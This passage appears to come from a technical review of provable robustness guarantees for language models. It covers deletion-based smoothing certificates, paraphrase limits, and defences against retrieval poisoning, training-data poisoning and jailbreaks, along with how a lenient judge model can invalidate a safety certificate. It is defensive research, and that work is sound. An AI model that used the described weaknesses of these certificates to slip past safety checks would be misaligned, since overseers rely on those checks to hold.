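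Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, solve this by deleting words instead of masking them. Deletion can turn texts of different lengths into the same shortened copy, so the proof can cover any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. If *p* is the chance of deleting each word, *a* the top label's share of the vote and *b* the runner-up's share, the certified radius is

*r* = ⌊log_*p*(1 − (*a* − *b*)/2)⌋

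where the brackets mean rounding down. With a 90% deletion rate and an 80% to 20% vote, the result is 3.4, so the vote can withstand any three edits. The reasoning is much the same as before. All three edited words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so at most 27.1% of the copies could change.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, an earlier masking method that covers only replacements. Both methods used a version of RoBERTa trained on masked or shortened texts. RoBERTa is much smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

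| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

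CERT-ED covers more kinds of edit without reducing the median radius, but the radius is small for texts of this length. On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median is six, the highest the formula allows at a 90% deletion rate, even with a unanimous vote. A higher deletion rate would raise that limit but leave less text for the classifier.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be easy to classify. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that texts keep roughly the same number of words on average. If a 230-word email keeps 23 words, a 1,000-word email would also keep about 23, with 97.7% deleted. By the fixed-rate formula, that would raise the limit from six edits to 29. The actual proof is more complicated because adding a word also changes the deletion rate.

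AdaptDel and a tuned version of it increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, with at most a small loss of accuracy. The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to only four or five more edits for a text of 200 words. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by the number of positions times the size of the vocabulary, which is about ten million at that length.

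*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives separate certificates for synonyms, reordering, insertions and deletions, based on the numbers that represent each word. When Huang and colleagues converted these into guarantees against arbitrary edits, the radius was zero for any text longer than two words.

### Why paraphrases fall outside the limit

The back-translation that made InCoder-6B write the opposite program involved at least seven edits to a 12-word phrase (three replacements and four deletions). Seven edits is more than CERT-ED could certify at a 90% deletion rate, even with a unanimous vote. The paraphrases in RobustAlpacaEval differed by about seven word changes for every ten words, so covering such a paraphrase of a 20-word request would need a certified radius of about 14 edits.

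A certified radius large enough to cover paraphrases would also cover edits that should change the answer. Deleting "not" from "the shop would not take it back" reverses the meaning with one edit. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one edit on "the acting is amateurish" is guaranteed to give "the acting is enthusiastic" the same label. A larger radius guarantees more of these mistakes. In their AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

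Another approach is to certify against random harmless edits instead of every possible edit. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that typos and formatting changes can shift a model's raw scores in a consistent direction. Subtracting the average shift makes the scores more stable, and it doesn't require retraining the whole model. One of their certificates limits the change in a score, with probability at least 1 − φ, to

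ε = *C* + √(*Vm*/φ)

*C* is the largest average shift, *V* is an upper bound on the variance of the change, and *m* is the number of inputs the guarantee covers. For one input and 95% confidence, the limit on the change is *C* plus 4.5 standard deviations. For 100 inputs at once, it is *C* plus 45 standard deviations, which few classifiers could tolerate.

This kind of guarantee could be more relevant to ordinary users if the random edits resemble what they type. But it allows rare failures, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee. The tests covered only classification, with the first generated token used as the label.

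### Why the proof doesn't carry over to free text

Two good summaries rarely match word for word, so a vote over masked copies of the input would have no majority answer to guarantee. Seferis, Wu and colleagues point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) that treating every possible answer as a separate class makes smoothing essentially useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

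Masking also harms an instruction more than a review. "Summarise this review in one sentence" has six words, and a 90% deletion rate would remove all of them from 53% of the copies. A spam filter can often recognise spam from a few scattered words, but a model can't follow an instruction when all of its words have been deleted.

Voting on one token at a time would reduce the number of options, but each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are unchanged. If an edit can change the first token, the certificate for the tenth no longer holds. A proof for a whole sequence therefore has to cover every token in order.

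Ghitu and Wicker provide a guarantee against a different threat, malicious changes to the training data. They split the data into separate parts, train a model on each part and have the models vote. If one token leads the runner-up by at least 2*k* + 1 votes, changing *k* training examples can't alter the result, because each example affects only one model. In one set of tests on models trained with human preferences, they certified sequences of eight tokens. The method doesn't protect against rewording, because every model receives the same reworded prompt and all the votes could change at once.

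Most users don't need every token of the output to stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the output avoids a specified harmful result. If a set of cleaning instructions changes to begin with "To" instead of "You", the output is not stable, but it is still valid as long as it avoids the specified harm, such as telling the reader to mix bleach with ammonia.

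### Certifying a yes-or-no property

If a judge classifies each response as "harmful" or "harmless", there are only two labels and the usual proof applies. Seferis and colleagues use this approach for models that read images, robots with a fixed list of commands, and free answers that a judge groups by meaning. Wang and colleagues similarly extend CluCERT to mathematics word problems.

The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for them. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the responses and has an error rate of *e*, the true share of acceptable responses is

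(*q* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If 80% are accepted and the error rate is 5%, the true share is 83.3%. They conclude that the accepted share *q* is a safe lower bound on the true share whenever *q* is above one half and the error rate *e* is below one half.

That conclusion depends on the judge approving bad responses at the same rate as it rejects good ones. Suppose only 40% of responses are acceptable, and the judge approves all of them but also a third of the bad ones. It then approves 60% of all responses with an error rate of only 20%, even though most of the responses are bad. A lenient judge can therefore make the certificate wrong, and language models used as judges may well be lenient. The proof also covers only noise added to the image, not changes to the text prompt.

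Research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, offers guarantees that cover changes to text. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) extends SmoothLLM, a defence that applies smoothing to prompts, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how easily random changes disrupt an attack. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) measures changes by the number of words replaced, but it assumes that the prompt's structural tokens stay the same, and many paraphrases would change them.

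A different kind of proof covers all the responses a model could give to one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable, and checks each complete response with a fixed program or judge. If responses with a total probability of 62% pass, 8% fail and 30% are still unchecked, the true pass rate must be between 62% and 92%. These limits are exact for that checker, need no random sampling, and hold for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

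But they apply to a single wording. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample and calculate a confidence interval. If 59 randomly chosen rewordings all proved safe, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such rewordings were unsafe. This would account for the randomness of the output and cover most rewordings, but the sample could easily miss one dangerous wording in a thousand.

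### Certifying a score or a distance

A certificate can also guarantee a minimum score while letting the text vary. Xiang and colleagues do this in RobustRAG, a system that answers questions using passages from a search engine, some of which may be malicious. The model answers from each small group of passages separately. RobustRAG then counts the keywords in these answers and gives the common ones to the model, which uses them to write a final answer.

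A malicious passage can affect only its own group, so it can change each keyword's count by at most one. Some keywords are common enough to be kept whatever the attacker does, and others are too rare to be kept. The program tries every combination of the keywords in between, generates an answer for each and takes the lowest score. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary search-based answering scored 69% and had no certified accuracy.

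This shows that proofs about free text are possible. However, the tests mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten and kept the question the same. A reworded question would reach every group, so it could change all the answers. For long answers, the guaranteed score also means little if the judge that assigns it is unreliable.

Another option is to guarantee that the output stays close to the original when the input changes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) generates outputs from many noisy copies of an input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of them under some measure of distance, and returns its centre. Suppose a ball of radius *R* around this centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any allowed change to the input. The new smallest ball has radius at most *R* and also contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls must share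 an output. That output is within *R* of both centres, so the centres are at most 2*R* apart. Finding the smallest ball is slow, and a faster approximation raises the limit to 3*R*.

Kumar and Goldstein prove this for small numerical changes, such as noise in an image, but the argument could be combined with masking. In the 20-word example, if 80% of the outputs were in the ball, at least 51.6% would still be in it after three words were replaced, so the final outputs would be within 2*R* of each other. But the model would have to write something useful from the two words left unmasked.

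It would also need a distance measure that reflects what matters to the reader. Measured by word overlap, the first accurate kettle summary is closer to the false one than to the other accurate one, so any limit loose enough to allow both accurate summaries would also allow the false one.

### Guarantees for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove something about every possible prompt, including every paraphrase. Their method, VALID, is meant to keep a specialised chatbot on topic. It adds a small guide model *G*, trained only on text about that topic, which never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes a response *y* of *N* tokens, and the program accepts it only if the main model's probability for *y* is at most 2^(*kN*) times the guide's. After *T* rejections, it declines to answer. For any prompt at all, the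 probability of producing *y* is then at most

2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

Suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01. With *k* = 2 and one attempt, the limit is about 10^−28.

This limit applies to one exact response, and there are too many off-topic responses to add up all their limits, so Emde and colleagues check a sample of them. The certificate doesn't address whether an on-topic answer is correct or whether two wordings of a question get the same answer, and a chatbot that declined every request would satisfy it.

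An exact guarantee is much easier for some harmless edits. If two prompts become identical after cleanup, and the model runs on the cleaned-up text, greedy decoding must give identical outputs of any length, provided the software rounds numbers the same way each time. If a product uses a fixed list of templates, running all of them on a known input gives a similar guarantee for that input. Neither method covers free rewording, such as a user asking for "the gist" instead of a summary.
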